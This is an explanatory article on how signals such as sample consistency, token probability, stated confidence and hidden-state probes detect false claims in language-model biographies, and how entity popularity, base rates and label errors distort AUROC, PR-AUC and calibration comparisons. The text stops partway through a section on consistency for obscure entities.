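# How entity popularity and subject area change which signals detect false claims in language model text

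## Claims, four kinds of signal, and how they are scored

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and selects one. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the finished sentence is true. A model asked for the life of a minor nineteenth-century painter may well produce several fluent paragraphs that mix correct and wrong dates, with nothing to mark which are which. Researchers call the wrong parts hallucinations. Some researchers try to find them without looking anything up, using only numbers obtained from the model while it writes or when someone queries it again.

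A signal is a number computed for a statement that should be higher when the statement is true. Four kinds are common in the literature: agreement among repeated answers, token probability, the model's stated confidence, and the output of a small classifier (a probe) applied to the model's internal activations. Much of the testing has used biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, and a ranking of signals based on those biographies may not hold for obscure people or for subjects such as pharmacology.

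### From a biography to labelled claims

A passage, or even a single sentence, can be partly right and partly wrong, so labelling the whole true or false is not useful. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Its unit is therefore the atomic fact, or claim, which is a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. For example, suppose a model, prompted for the life of an invented botanist, writes: "Ilse Varnholt was a German botanist, born in 1921. She studied in Vienna, described two species of orchid and died in Bremen." This passage contains six claims: she was German; she was a botanist; she was born in 1921; she studied in Vienna; she described two species of orchid; and she died in Bremen.

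In practice, another language model splits the text into claims. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, used a prompt that calls for one fact per line, roughly subject, verb and object, with the person's name in place of any pronoun so that each claim can stand alone. One example in the prompt splits a single sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. Three of them are that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission, and the same with the year 1969 added. Because these claims overlap, naming the wrong mission would make two of them false. Otherwise the splitting seems dependable. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated its source text, 13 that made no sense without their context, and three omissions.

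Next, each claim needs a label. Min and colleagues drew 183 people with Wikipedia pages, gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name, and set aside the replies in which the model declined to answer. Annotators then corrected a draft list of claims from InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. A second group of annotators marked a claim Irrelevant if it had nothing to do with the prompt, and otherwise looked it up in the English Wikipedia and marked it Supported or Not-supported. For a text $y$ with the set of claims $A_y$ and a reference source $C$, the score is the supported share:

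$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so they lower the score. The score rests on three assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate, every claim has equal weight, and the source neither contradicts nor repeats itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), which presents an open-source version of the tool, restates these assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia satisfy them fairly well, which is one reason Min and colleagues chose biographies.

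Whether a claim is supported is not quite the same as whether it is true. If the reference article on Varnholt gives her birth year as 1912 and never mentions orchids, both claims are labelled Not-supported, though the article contradicts the first and does not mention the second, which may be true. Such cases are not rare. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a search-based system, and found seven that could be settled only by reading the whole page, often because an expected fact was missing (for instance, a film credit that appears on neither the actress's page nor the film's). Detection research nonetheless usually treats Not-supported claims as false.

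Human labelling cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic labeller. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia, places them in a prompt with the claim, and has a language model answer "True or False?". The best variants came within two percentage points of the FActScore computed from human labels. But FActScore averages over many claims, so wrong Supported and wrong Not-supported labels can offset each other, which doesn't happen when a signal is tested against individual labels. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) compared FActScore's automatic labels with human ones on a small set of English claims and found them 77.2% accurate. Newer labelling models may do better. When Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade claims that Gemini-2.5-Flash had already graded, the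 two agreed on 89 to 92% of them. However, two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a human check.

### Consistency

The idea behind the first signal is that a model which has learned a fact will tend to repeat it, while an invented detail will vary from one attempt to the next. Someone runs the same prompt $m$ more times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, which gives the sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$. A natural language inference (NLI) model then compares each of them with the claim $s$. An NLI model is a classifier that takes two texts and outputs probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Bouchard and colleagues define the score as the mean entailment probability $p_e$:

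$$\text{consistency}(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_e(y_j, s)$$

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) includes a yes-or-no score, which is the fraction of samples that support a claim. If six of ten newly generated biographies of Varnholt mention her two orchids, the claim about the orchids scores 0.6.

The other four samples may give a different number of species, or they may leave orchids out. The formula above lowers the score in both cases. A second version in *Atomic Calibration* ignores samples that omit the claim and divides the number of supporting samples by the number that either support or conflict with it. If all four leave orchids out, the claim's score rises from 0.6 to 1.0. The choice of formula matters for minor details, which a short biography may omit however well the model has learned them.

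Consistency can be measured from the model's text alone, so it works through any commercial interface, but it takes a lot of computation. Bouchard and colleagues drew ten samples per prompt, so a response with about 25 claims required about 250 NLI comparisons. For a dataset of several hundred prompts, the comparisons took around 2.5 hours on one modest graphics card, not counting the time to generate the samples. They saw little gain beyond five samples, so a user can halve the computation by drawing five instead of ten.

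The same comparison includes two more elaborate versions of this signal. Graph-based scorers also split every sampled answer into claims, pool the distinct ones, link each claim to the answers that entail it, and score a claim by how central it is in the resulting network. Claim-QA scorers turn the claim into a question ("Where did Ilse Varnholt study?"), have the model answer it several times, and measure whether the answers agree. By Bouchard and colleagues' formulas, a response with 25 claims needs 11 extra generations for plain consistency with ten samples, 31 for the graph-based method, and 176 for claim-QA with one question per claim and six answers per question.

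### Likelihood

The probabilities a model computes for each token can also serve as scores for the text it generates. Scoring a claim this way requires knowing which tokens express it, because a claim is a rewritten sentence rather than a stretch of the original. Fadeeva and colleagues had a language model list the words of the original sentence from which each claim derives. For Vicuna 13B, one of their models, they dropped the roughly 5% of claims that had no match.

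Let $C$ now stand for the positions of the matched tokens, $x_j$ for the token at position $j$ and $x_{<j}$ for everything before it. The simplest score is the mean token log-probability:

$$\ell(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} \log P(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

It is zero when the model was certain of every token and falls as the tokens become less expected. Perplexity, a measure common in the literature, is $\exp(-\ell(C))$ and carries the same information with the order reversed. Another option is the plain product of the probabilities, which penalises long claims because every further factor can only shrink it. (Fadeeva and colleagues write their scores as uncertainties, high for suspect claims. Turning them round changes nothing of substance.)

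A token can be improbable for reasons unrelated to truth. Fadeeva and colleagues separate three sources of uncertainty: which kind of fact comes next (a place of study or a year, for example), which of several equivalent wordings to use, and the fact itself. Only the third is a sign of possible error, and their measure, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), is designed to isolate it.

The procedure goes word by word. At each content word they take the ten most probable alternatives, put each in place of the word the model chose, and have an NLI model compare the altered claim with the original up to that point. An alternative that entails the original keeps its meaning. One that contradicts it gives a different answer to the same implicit question. Anything neutral belongs to a different kind of statement, and the calculation ignores it. The score of the word is

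$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in \text{entail}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k \in \text{entail}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j}) + \sum_{k \in \text{contradict}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}$$

where $x_j^k$ is the $k$-th alternative and the chosen word itself counts among the entailing ones.

Suppose a model has written "She studied in" and assigns these probabilities to the next word: Vienna (0.33), Wien (0.03), Berlin (0.08), Munich (0.04), 1940 (0.30) and 1939 (0.22). The plain probability of "Vienna" is only 0.33, largely because the two years take up more than half of the total. Giving a year would make a different claim, so the CCP leaves the years out. It divides the probability of the words that entail the claim (0.36 for Vienna and Wien) by the probability of those that either entail or contradict it (0.48 once Berlin and Munich are added), which gives 0.75. The score is higher because the uncertainty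 was mostly about whether to give a city or a year, rather than which city. Function words such as "in" get a CCP of 1, and the claim's score is the product of the CCPs of its words.

The derivation assumes that each meaning belongs to only one kind of claim and that the NLI model sorts the alternatives correctly from a fragment of text. Fadeeva and colleagues acknowledge that the NLI model's behaviour in other domains and genres needs more careful study, which matters directly when moving beyond biographies.

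Likelihood scores take little extra computation because the model already produces the probabilities when it generates text. Fadeeva and colleagues took 18.5 seconds to generate 100 biographies and compute the product of token probabilities, and using CCP raised that to 20.1 seconds (excluding splitting and matching). However, according to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), most methods of this family need access to the token probabilities ("gray-box" access), and methods without it rely on sampled text or on a second model as a proxy. Access can also be partial. When Fadeeva and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI's interface returned at most five alternatives per token, half the number CCP normally uses.

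### Stated confidence and P(True)

Another signal is verbalized confidence, the model's own stated confidence in a claim, converted to a number between 0 and 1. Bouchard and colleagues show the model the original question and one claim, and ask it to choose one of six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" through "Fairly possible (60%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". *Atomic Calibration* has the model rate its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The signal is coarse, since six phrases allow only six values and many claims get the same score.

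P(True) gets round the coarseness. The prompt has the model judge whether the claim is true, and the score is the probability of "True" as the first token $t_1$ of the reply, whatever the model then goes on to write:

$$P(\text{True}) = P(t_1 = \text{``True''} \mid \text{question}, s)$$

Like the likelihood scores, this requires token probabilities, but it uses the probabilities of a verdict on the claim rather than those of the original text's wording. *Atomic Calibration* tests it with the claim alone and with added context, which is either the passage the claim came from or the prompt behind it. Testing the claim alone avoids influence from neighbouring claims, while context helps the model interpret the claim correctly, which could matter when a person shares a name with someone better known.

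Both forms need one more query per claim, or about 25 for a typical response, and each query needs only a very short answer. Neither form requires sampled answers or training.

### Probes

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for that token, its hidden state. A probe is a classifier that learns to read such states. In the simplest form one averages the hidden states $h_j$ at some layer over the tokens of the claim, multiplies by a vector of learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

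$$\text{probe}(C) = \sigma\left(w^\top \bar{h}_C + b\right), \qquad \bar{h}_C = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} h_j, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training on a set of labelled claims adjusts the weights so that supported claims score high and unsupported ones score low. The language model stays frozen, so its output does not change.

Probes have since become more complicated. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier probes that apply linear models and small neural networks to hidden states. It also describes Lookback Lens, which replaces the hidden states with attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. For every attention head, Lookback Lens computes the share of attention that goes to the prompt rather than to the text generated so far, and feeds these shares to a linear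 model. The paper's own probe takes the attention weights to the few preceding tokens and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, and passes both through a small transformer, the same type of network as the language model.

All of them need access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on models available only through a commercial interface. They also need labeled claims for training. Shelmanov and colleagues had GPT-4o split the training texts into claims, reason about each one, and then reduce its verdict to one word (supported, unsupported or unknown). For the largest set, 3,300 biography prompts, this cost around $100 per language model. A probe trained on one model's activations generally doesn't work on another's, so each new model means paying for labels again. Once trained, a probe needs very little compute to score a claim. Shelmanov and colleagues chose fairly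 famous names for the training prompts to make the task neither very hard nor trivial for the model. As a result, their probes were trained on few claims about obscure people.

| Signal | What it reads | Labelled claims for training | Extra work for a text with 25 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Sampled answers | None | 5 to 10 further answers, each compared with every claim |
| Mean token log-probability | Probabilities of the chosen tokens | None | Almost none |
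| CCP | Probabilities of about ten alternatives per word | None | An NLI comparison for each alternative |
| Stated confidence | The model's reply | None | 25 short queries |
| P(True) | Probability of one token in the reply | None | 25 short queries |
| Probe | Hidden states or attention weights | Thousands, for each language model | Almost none after training |

"None" in the third column applies only to ranking claims. Flagging them also requires a cut-off, which Fadeeva and colleagues choose using a labelled validation set.

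### Comparing scores with labels

Suppose ten sampled biographies of Varnholt give these consistency scores (all invented):

| Claim | Label | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Botanist | Supported | 1.0 |
| German | Supported | 0.9 |
| Two species of orchid | Not-supported | 0.6 |
| Studied in Vienna | Supported | 0.5 |
| Died in Bremen | Supported | 0.3 |
| Born in 1921 | Not-supported | 0.3 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counted as half. Four supported and two unsupported claims make eight pairs. Three supported claims score higher than the birth year, at 0.3, and Bremen ties with it, for 3.5 points. Only "botanist" and "German" score higher than the orchids, at 0.6, for 2 points. The AUROC is 5.5/8, or 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.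 AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it works for any signal, including a log-probability, which is never positive. In a real test, the pairs also mix claims from different biographies, so a signal can raise its AUROC by giving low scores to every claim about a person whom the model describes badly.

PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a signal detects false claims. Claims that score at or below a chosen cut-off are flagged as false. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that are flagged. A cut-off of 0.3 flags the Bremen and birth-year claims, so precision and recall are both 0.5. Raising it to 0.5 also flags the Vienna claim, which lowers precision to a third and leaves recall unchanged. At 0.6 the orchid claim is flagged too, so precision returns to 0.5 and recall reaches 1. A common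 way to compute the area is to multiply each precision by the recall gained at that step and add the results, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

A random detector would have a PR-AUC of about 0.33 here, the base rate, because two of the six claims are false. The base rate varies by subject (in tests by Shelmanov and colleagues, it is 0.29 for biographies and 0.10 for films), so a PR-AUC is hard to interpret without it. Papers also differ in which class they target. Fadeeva and colleagues look for unsupported claims. Bouchard and colleagues report claim-level values of 0.72 to 0.90 for biographies, with 65 to 79% of the claims correct. Values that high alongside their modest AUROCs make sense only if the true claims are the target, so the two papers' values are not comparable.

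Calibration is a different property from separation. *Atomic Calibration* defines it for single claims: among all claims with confidence $\beta$, a share $\beta$ should be true. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. It sorts $N$ claims into bins $B_1, \dots, B_K$ by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and the share of true claims, weighted by the size of each bin:

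$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share true}(B_k) - \text{mean confidence}(B_k)\bigr|$$

With two bins split at 0.5, the lower bin holds Bremen and the birth year, with mean confidence 0.3 and one of the two claims true, a gap of 0.2. The upper bin holds the other four claims, with mean confidence 0.75 and three of the four true, so it has no gap. The ECE is 2/6 × 0.2, about 0.07. Halving every score keeps the claims in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.69, but the ECE rises to 0.37. Giving every claim a score of 0.67 instead reduces the ECE almost to zero but lowers the AUROC to 0.5.

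ECE makes sense only for scores that can be read as probabilities of truth. Stated confidence, P(True) and probe outputs can be read this way, and researchers commonly treat consistency the same way. Mean log-probabilities must first be mapped to probabilities of truth. Fadeeva and colleagues did not measure the calibration of CCP, but noted that such a mapping could be added afterwards.

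## What it means for a signal to get worse and for the ranking to change

When a test gives worse results for little-known people than for famous ones, any of four things may have happened. The model may be less accurate, making more false claims about little-known people. A signal may separate true from false claims less well, which lowers its AUROC. Its confidence may match the share of true claims less closely, which raises its ECE. Or the ranking of two signals may have reversed, so that the better one for famous people is the worse one for little-known people. Each of these can occur without the others, except that the ranking cannot reverse unless at least one signal's AUROC changes.

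### The same detector with more false claims

Take a detector that catches 70% of false claims and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. Among 1,000 claims of which 10% are false, it flags 70 of the 100 false claims and 180 of the 900 true ones, so its precision is 70/250, or 28%. If half of the 1,000 claims are false, it flags 350 false claims and 100 true ones, and its precision is 350/450, or 78%. The detector is the same in both cases. Only the base rate $\pi$ has changed:

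$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.7\,\pi}{0.7\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi)}$$

Someone who saw only the precision would conclude that the detector works much better on the material where the model does worse. PR-AUC has the same weakness because it averages precision over many cut-offs. Shelmanov and colleagues tested eight subjects with different base rates, so the raw PR-AUC values for those subjects are not comparable.

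AUROC avoids this problem because it does not vary with the base rate, as Kallus and Zhou (2019) point out in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*. For a detector that only flags or passes a claim, AUROC is the average of the share of false claims it flags and the share of true claims it passes. Here that is (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75 at any base rate. AUROC stays constant only if the score distributions within true claims and within false claims do not change. If false claims about obscure people are harder to spot, AUROC falls because the signal has become worse at detecting them.

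Calibration does depend on the base rate. Suppose the same detector outputs a probability that a claim is true instead of a flag. With 10% of claims false, the calibrated values are 0.96 for the claims it passes (720 of 750 are true) and 0.72 for those it flags (180 of 250). With 50% false, they are 0.73 and 0.22. If the detector kept giving 0.96 and 0.72, its mean confidence would be 0.85 on claims of which half are true, for an ECE of 0.35. So a signal whose scores stay the same while the model becomes less accurate loses calibration, even though it separates true claims from false ones as well as before. To stay calibrated, its scores would have to fall along with the model's accuracy.

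The rows below give one change at a time, each for 1,000 invented claims.

| Change | True claims | Score of passed claims (true) | Score of flagged claims (true) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 900 | 0.96 (720 of 750) | 0.72 (180 of 250) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Accuracy falls | 500 | 0.73 (400 of 550) | 0.22 (100 of 450) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Separation falls | 900 | 0.93 (630 of 680) | 0.84 (270 of 320) | 0.60 | 0 |
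| Calibration worsens | 900 | 0.76 (720 of 750) | 0.52 (180 of 250) | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Good separation with bad calibration occurs in practice. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports on models that answered specialty examination questions and diagnostic cases. One of them, Microsoft-Decision-1, reached an AUROC of 0.811 but an ECE of 0.331, because it was far too confident throughout. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because stated confidence and agreement among a handful of samples may still rank correct answers above wrong ones, even though stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement can take only a few values.

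### A score that depends only on popularity

AUROC has a weakness of its own, which appears when a test set mixes groups. Suppose it contains 1,000 claims about head entities, 10% of them false, and 1,000 about tail entities, 50% of them false. A score gives 1 to every head claim and 0 to every tail claim, without looking at the claims at all. AUROC compares each of the 1,400 true claims with each of the 600 false ones, which makes 840,000 pairs of four kinds:

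| True claim about | False claim about | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head entity | Tail entity | 900 × 500 = 450,000 | 1 |
| Tail entity | Head entity | 500 × 100 = 50,000 | 0 |
| Head entity | Head entity | 900 × 100 = 90,000 | ½ (tie) |
| Tail entity | Tail entity | 500 × 500 = 250,000 | ½ (tie) |

The total credit is 450,000 + 45,000 + 125,000 = 620,000, so the pooled AUROC is 620,000/840,000, or about 0.74. Every pair within the head group is a tie, as is every pair within the tail group, so the AUROC within each group is 0.50.

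Kallus and Zhou prove the general version, in which the pooled value is a weighted sum over all combinations of groups. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), which deals with predicting whether a model's attempt at a problem will succeed, writes it in two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both claims come from the same group. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.40, the within-group value is 0.50, and the between-group value is 450/500, or 0.90. The pooled figure also depends on the mix of entities. If tail claims made up a tenth of the test set instead of half, the pooled figure for the same score would be 0.65.

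A signal with an AUROC of 0.70 for each of the four kinds of pair also has a pooled AUROC of 0.70, which is lower than the popularity score's. Within each popularity group, however, its AUROC is 0.20 higher than the popularity score's. The popularity score cannot help a reader decide which claims in an obscure botanist's biography to doubt, so results have to be reported within popularity groups.

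Real signals are rarely so crude, but they can contain much of the same information. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared four scores based on token probabilities for five reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. They tested whether each score could pick out the questions a model tends to get right, and whether it could pick out the right answers among several to the same question. For every model, every score did better at picking out questions. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, all four scores were close to guessing at picking out right answers to the same question.

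Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly. Its only input was a small text encoder's output for the question. The AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets and was highest on ParaRel, a set of factual questions on which the model's accuracy differs sharply between domains. When the training and test questions came from different ParaRel domains, the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, so most of the classifier's success there had come from differences in the model's accuracy between domains.

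Controlling for difficulty doesn't always change the order of the signals, though. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares stated confidence with an experience-based estimate called XCONF on nine benchmarks and four models. XCONF led by 0.08 on all attempts, and by 0.05 (0.79 against 0.74) when the comparison used only pairs of attempts at equally difficult questions.

Sorting people into popularity groups controls for popularity only coarsely. The within-group values in the example are exactly 0.50 because the score takes one value per group. A score based on page views would still do somewhat better than 0.50 within a broad tail group, because some people in it are much more obscure than others. The strictest comparison is within a single biography, as Zhou and colleagues do within a single question, but it excludes any text whose claims all have the same label.

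Within-group AUROCs are also not enough to judge a signal when one cut-off applies to every claim. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, and its AUROC was 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white defendants, which looks fairly even. But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was compared with a white defendant who reoffended violently, the model ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time. With the races reversed, the figure was 81%. Similarly, a signal could often rank true claims about little-known people below false claims about famous ones, even when both within-group AUROCs look good.

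### When two signals swap places

Suppose signal A has an AUROC of 0.85 for head entities and 0.65 for tail entities, while signal B goes from 0.80 to 0.70. Both get worse, but A falls further, so A is better for head entities but B is better for tail entities. In this example, each signal averages 0.75 across the two groups, so the averages don't show the change in ranking. If B had fallen to 0.60 instead, both signals would still have gotten worse, but A would have remained better for both groups.

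A larger swap in ranking occurred on the rearranged ParaRel data. Seo and colleagues compared a probe on hidden states with a confidence score based on the probabilities of the first answer token when the prompt asks for a one-word answer. The probe led by 0.89 to 0.69 on the original data but trailed by 0.70 to 0.73 when training and testing used separate domains. On another dataset, HotpotQA, removing the yes-or-no questions turned the probe's lead of 0.81 to 0.78 into a deficit of 0.732 to 0.738. A difference of 0.006 between two single values is not good evidence of a swap. The ParaRel change is much more convincing because the probe's initial lead was so large, though its final deficit is also small. Both experiments used the signals to assess whole answers before the model wrote them, so the results don't settle what happens with claims in a long text.

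To establish a reordering, a study should:

- score the same claims with both signals;
- compare the scores with the same truth labels, from a source independent of both signals;
- report the results within each popularity group or subject;
- give a confidence interval for the difference between the two signals in each group.

Comparing signals on the same claims can be difficult because each signal may fail to score different ones. A claim without matching tokens has no likelihood score but can still have a consistency score. A consistency formula that counts only the samples that mention a claim has no value when no other sample mentions it. If these gaps are more common for obscure entities, each signal is evaluated on a different, easier subset of claims. The remedy is to compare signals only on claims that all of them can score, and to report how many claims this excludes.

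The intervals should be calculated for the difference between the two AUROCs because single AUROCs are noisy. By the usual formula, an AUROC of 0.70 from 50 true and 50 false claims has a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.80, even if the claims are independent. Separate intervals that wide are far too imprecise to detect a gap of 0.05. But both signals are tested on the same claims, and an unusually easy sample tends to raise both AUROCs, so subtracting one from the other cancels some of the noise.

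A paired bootstrap takes advantage of this. It draws people from the test set at random with replacement, computes both AUROCs on their claims, records the difference, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval. The bootstrap draws people rather than single claims because a model that confuses one botanist with another will get many claims wrong at once. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, use a paired bootstrap over test questions in addition to 100 randomised runs, because the bootstrap measures how well a result carries over to new questions. They also average the AUROCs of their four subsets instead of using a pooled value.

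Suppose the interval for A minus B is 0.01 to 0.09 for head entities and −0.12 to 0.02 for tail entities. These data support using A for head entities, but they don't show that B is better for tail entities, because the tail interval includes zero. Showing that the ranking reverses requires one interval entirely above zero and the other entirely below it.

### Labels that share a signal's mistakes

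No set of labels is perfect, and whether the errors matter depends on where they come from. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what happens when label errors are unrelated to the signal. Let $u$ be the share of claims labelled true that really are true, and $v$ the share of claims labelled false that really are false. Their result simplifies to

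$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (u + v - 1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.8$, true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.75 are measured as 0.745 and 0.675. Both move towards 0.5 but keep their order as long as $u + v$ is above 1. These errors can still create a false decline. For example, $u + v - 1$ might be 0.9 for head entities and 0.6 for tail entities, perhaps because short Wikipedia articles leave out true facts. A signal with a true AUROC of 0.80 in both groups would then seem to drop from 0.77 to 0.68, and every other signal would seem to drop too.

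Errors that the labels share with a signal are worse, because they can change how the signals rank. Santilli and colleagues tested eight signals with seven ways of labelling answers and found that the ranking depended on the labelling. Answer length was one cause, because sequence probability and some labelling methods based on word overlap both penalise long answers. With labels based on word overlap or text embeddings, answer length alone competed well with proper signals. When a language model did the labelling, answer length came last. The language model's labels also agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers.

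Labels derived from consistency show the same defect more clearly. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 70 true and 30 false. It repeats 60 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones in nearly every sample, but is inconsistent on the rest. A consistency signal gives high scores to the repeated claims and low scores to the others. Measured against the truth, its AUROC is (60/70 + 20/30)/2, or 0.76. A probe that gives high scores to 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, regardless of the model's consistency, has an AUROC of 0.85 and is the better signal.

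If we replace the truth labels with consistency labels, which count a claim as true if the model repeats it, the consistency signal's AUROC becomes 1.00 and the probe's falls to 0.68. The probe gives low scores to eight of the ten false claims that the model repeats. We want it to find such self-consistent errors, but the new labels count these low scores as mistakes. The consistency signal misses all ten, which the new labels count as correct. Computing the signal from fresh samples would bring its AUROC below 1.00, but it would keep its advantage because both sets of samples come from the same model and contain the same repeated errors.

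This matters for the evidence about rare entities because *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) labels claims by how often 20 samples contradict them. The bias may also differ between groups. If self-consistent errors make up a larger share of false claims in one group than in another, consistency labels can make two signals appear to swap rank when truth labels would show no swap, or can hide a real swap. Santilli and colleagues warn of a similar problem when one language model both labels the answers and supplies the signal. A probe can also get an inflated score if its training and test labels come from the same labeller, because it can learn the labeller's mistakes along with the facts.

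## Rare entities: accuracy and the four signals

### Popularity and accuracy

Researchers cannot directly observe how well a model has learned the facts about a person, so they sort people by a count that should correlate with it. One common count is the monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page. Another is the number of statements about the person in Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia. Each statement gives one property and its value, such as a date of birth. A third is the number of documents in the model's training data that mention the person. Document counts measure the cause most directly, because the model learns its facts from those documents, but most developers keep their training data private. Page views jump when a film about someone comes out, and statement counts depend on how diligent volunteer editors are, so the same person could be obscure by one measure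 and moderately well known by another.

The cut-offs differ as well. Zhang and colleagues count people with fewer than 10,000 page views a month as tail, those with up to 100,000 as torso and the rest as head. Most Wikipedia articles draw far fewer than 10,000 views, so their tail includes both fairly well-known people and people hardly anyone looks up.

The more training documents a fact appears in, the more often it shapes the model's weights, and a fact that appears in only two may leave almost no trace. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each of a large set of questions and found that accuracy rose with the count. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that accuracy similarly rose with an entity's page views on PopQA, a question set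 they built to include little-known entities. Min and colleagues grouped the people in their biography test by frequency and found that FActScores fell as the names became rarer, even for the search-based PerplexityAI.

Newer models do not all follow this pattern. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models for everything they could state about random Wikipedia subjects, such as people, places and events, as short subject–property–value facts. They split 600 subjects into three groups of 200 by their number of Wikidata statements. Llama 4 Scout then checked 500 facts per model in each group against passages from Wikipedia and the web. It is one of the three models in the table below, so it also checked its own facts. Precision is the share of a model's facts that the passages support, and recall is the share of the facts in the reference texts that the model produced.

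| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 0.374 | 0.428 | 0.480 |
| | Recall | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.472 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.434 |
| | Recall | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 0.690 | 0.642 | 0.622 |
| | Recall | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.472 |

Each precision value is based on 500 facts, so a difference below about 0.06 could easily be chance. DeepSeek's rise of 0.106 is well above that, and Llama's changes are below it. GPT-5.4's fall of 0.068 is slightly larger than 0.06, so it is probably real, and it is in the opposite direction to the older results.

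Part of the explanation may be that GPT-5.4 is more selective in the facts it outputs. The prompt calls for an empty list if the subject is unfamiliar, perhaps 5 or 10 facts if it is less popular, and 50 to 100 or more if it is very popular. In a separate test by subject type, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, and 69% of the facts it gave about the others had support. A model that outputs only the facts it is most likely to get right about obscure subjects can be more precise on them than on famous ones.

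The way facts were checked could also contribute to this result. Across the 20 models in the main test, the passages contradicted only 7.0% of the facts and left 43.8% undecided, so an unsupported fact is not always false. When a model states a hundred facts about a famous subject, one Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents may well miss some of the true ones. The test also leaves out the most obscure subjects, since every article had to have at least 2,000 characters and ten Wikidata statements.

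Invented subjects are the extreme case of rarity. Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 of them, such as the Valdora Strait and the Helios Prize for Digital Arts. GPT-5.4 produced claims for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43, and Llama 4 Scout for 91. DeepSeek produced around 45 claims for each subject it wrote about, compared with about 10 for GPT-5.4 and 7 for Llama.

So the share of false claims about obscure people depends on both what a model has learned and how readily it declines to answer. Two models prompted with the same names can therefore produce very different sets of claims on which to test a signal.

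### Consistency: guesses that scatter and guesses that repeat

Obscurity should help the consistency signal in one respect. If a model has learned nothing about Ilse Varnholt's birth and picks a year at random from 50 plausible ones, another sample has only a 1 in 50 chance of repeating that year, so the false claim gets a very low score. But her name sounds German, so the model may give her nationality as "German" in every sample, whether she was German, Austrian or Swiss.

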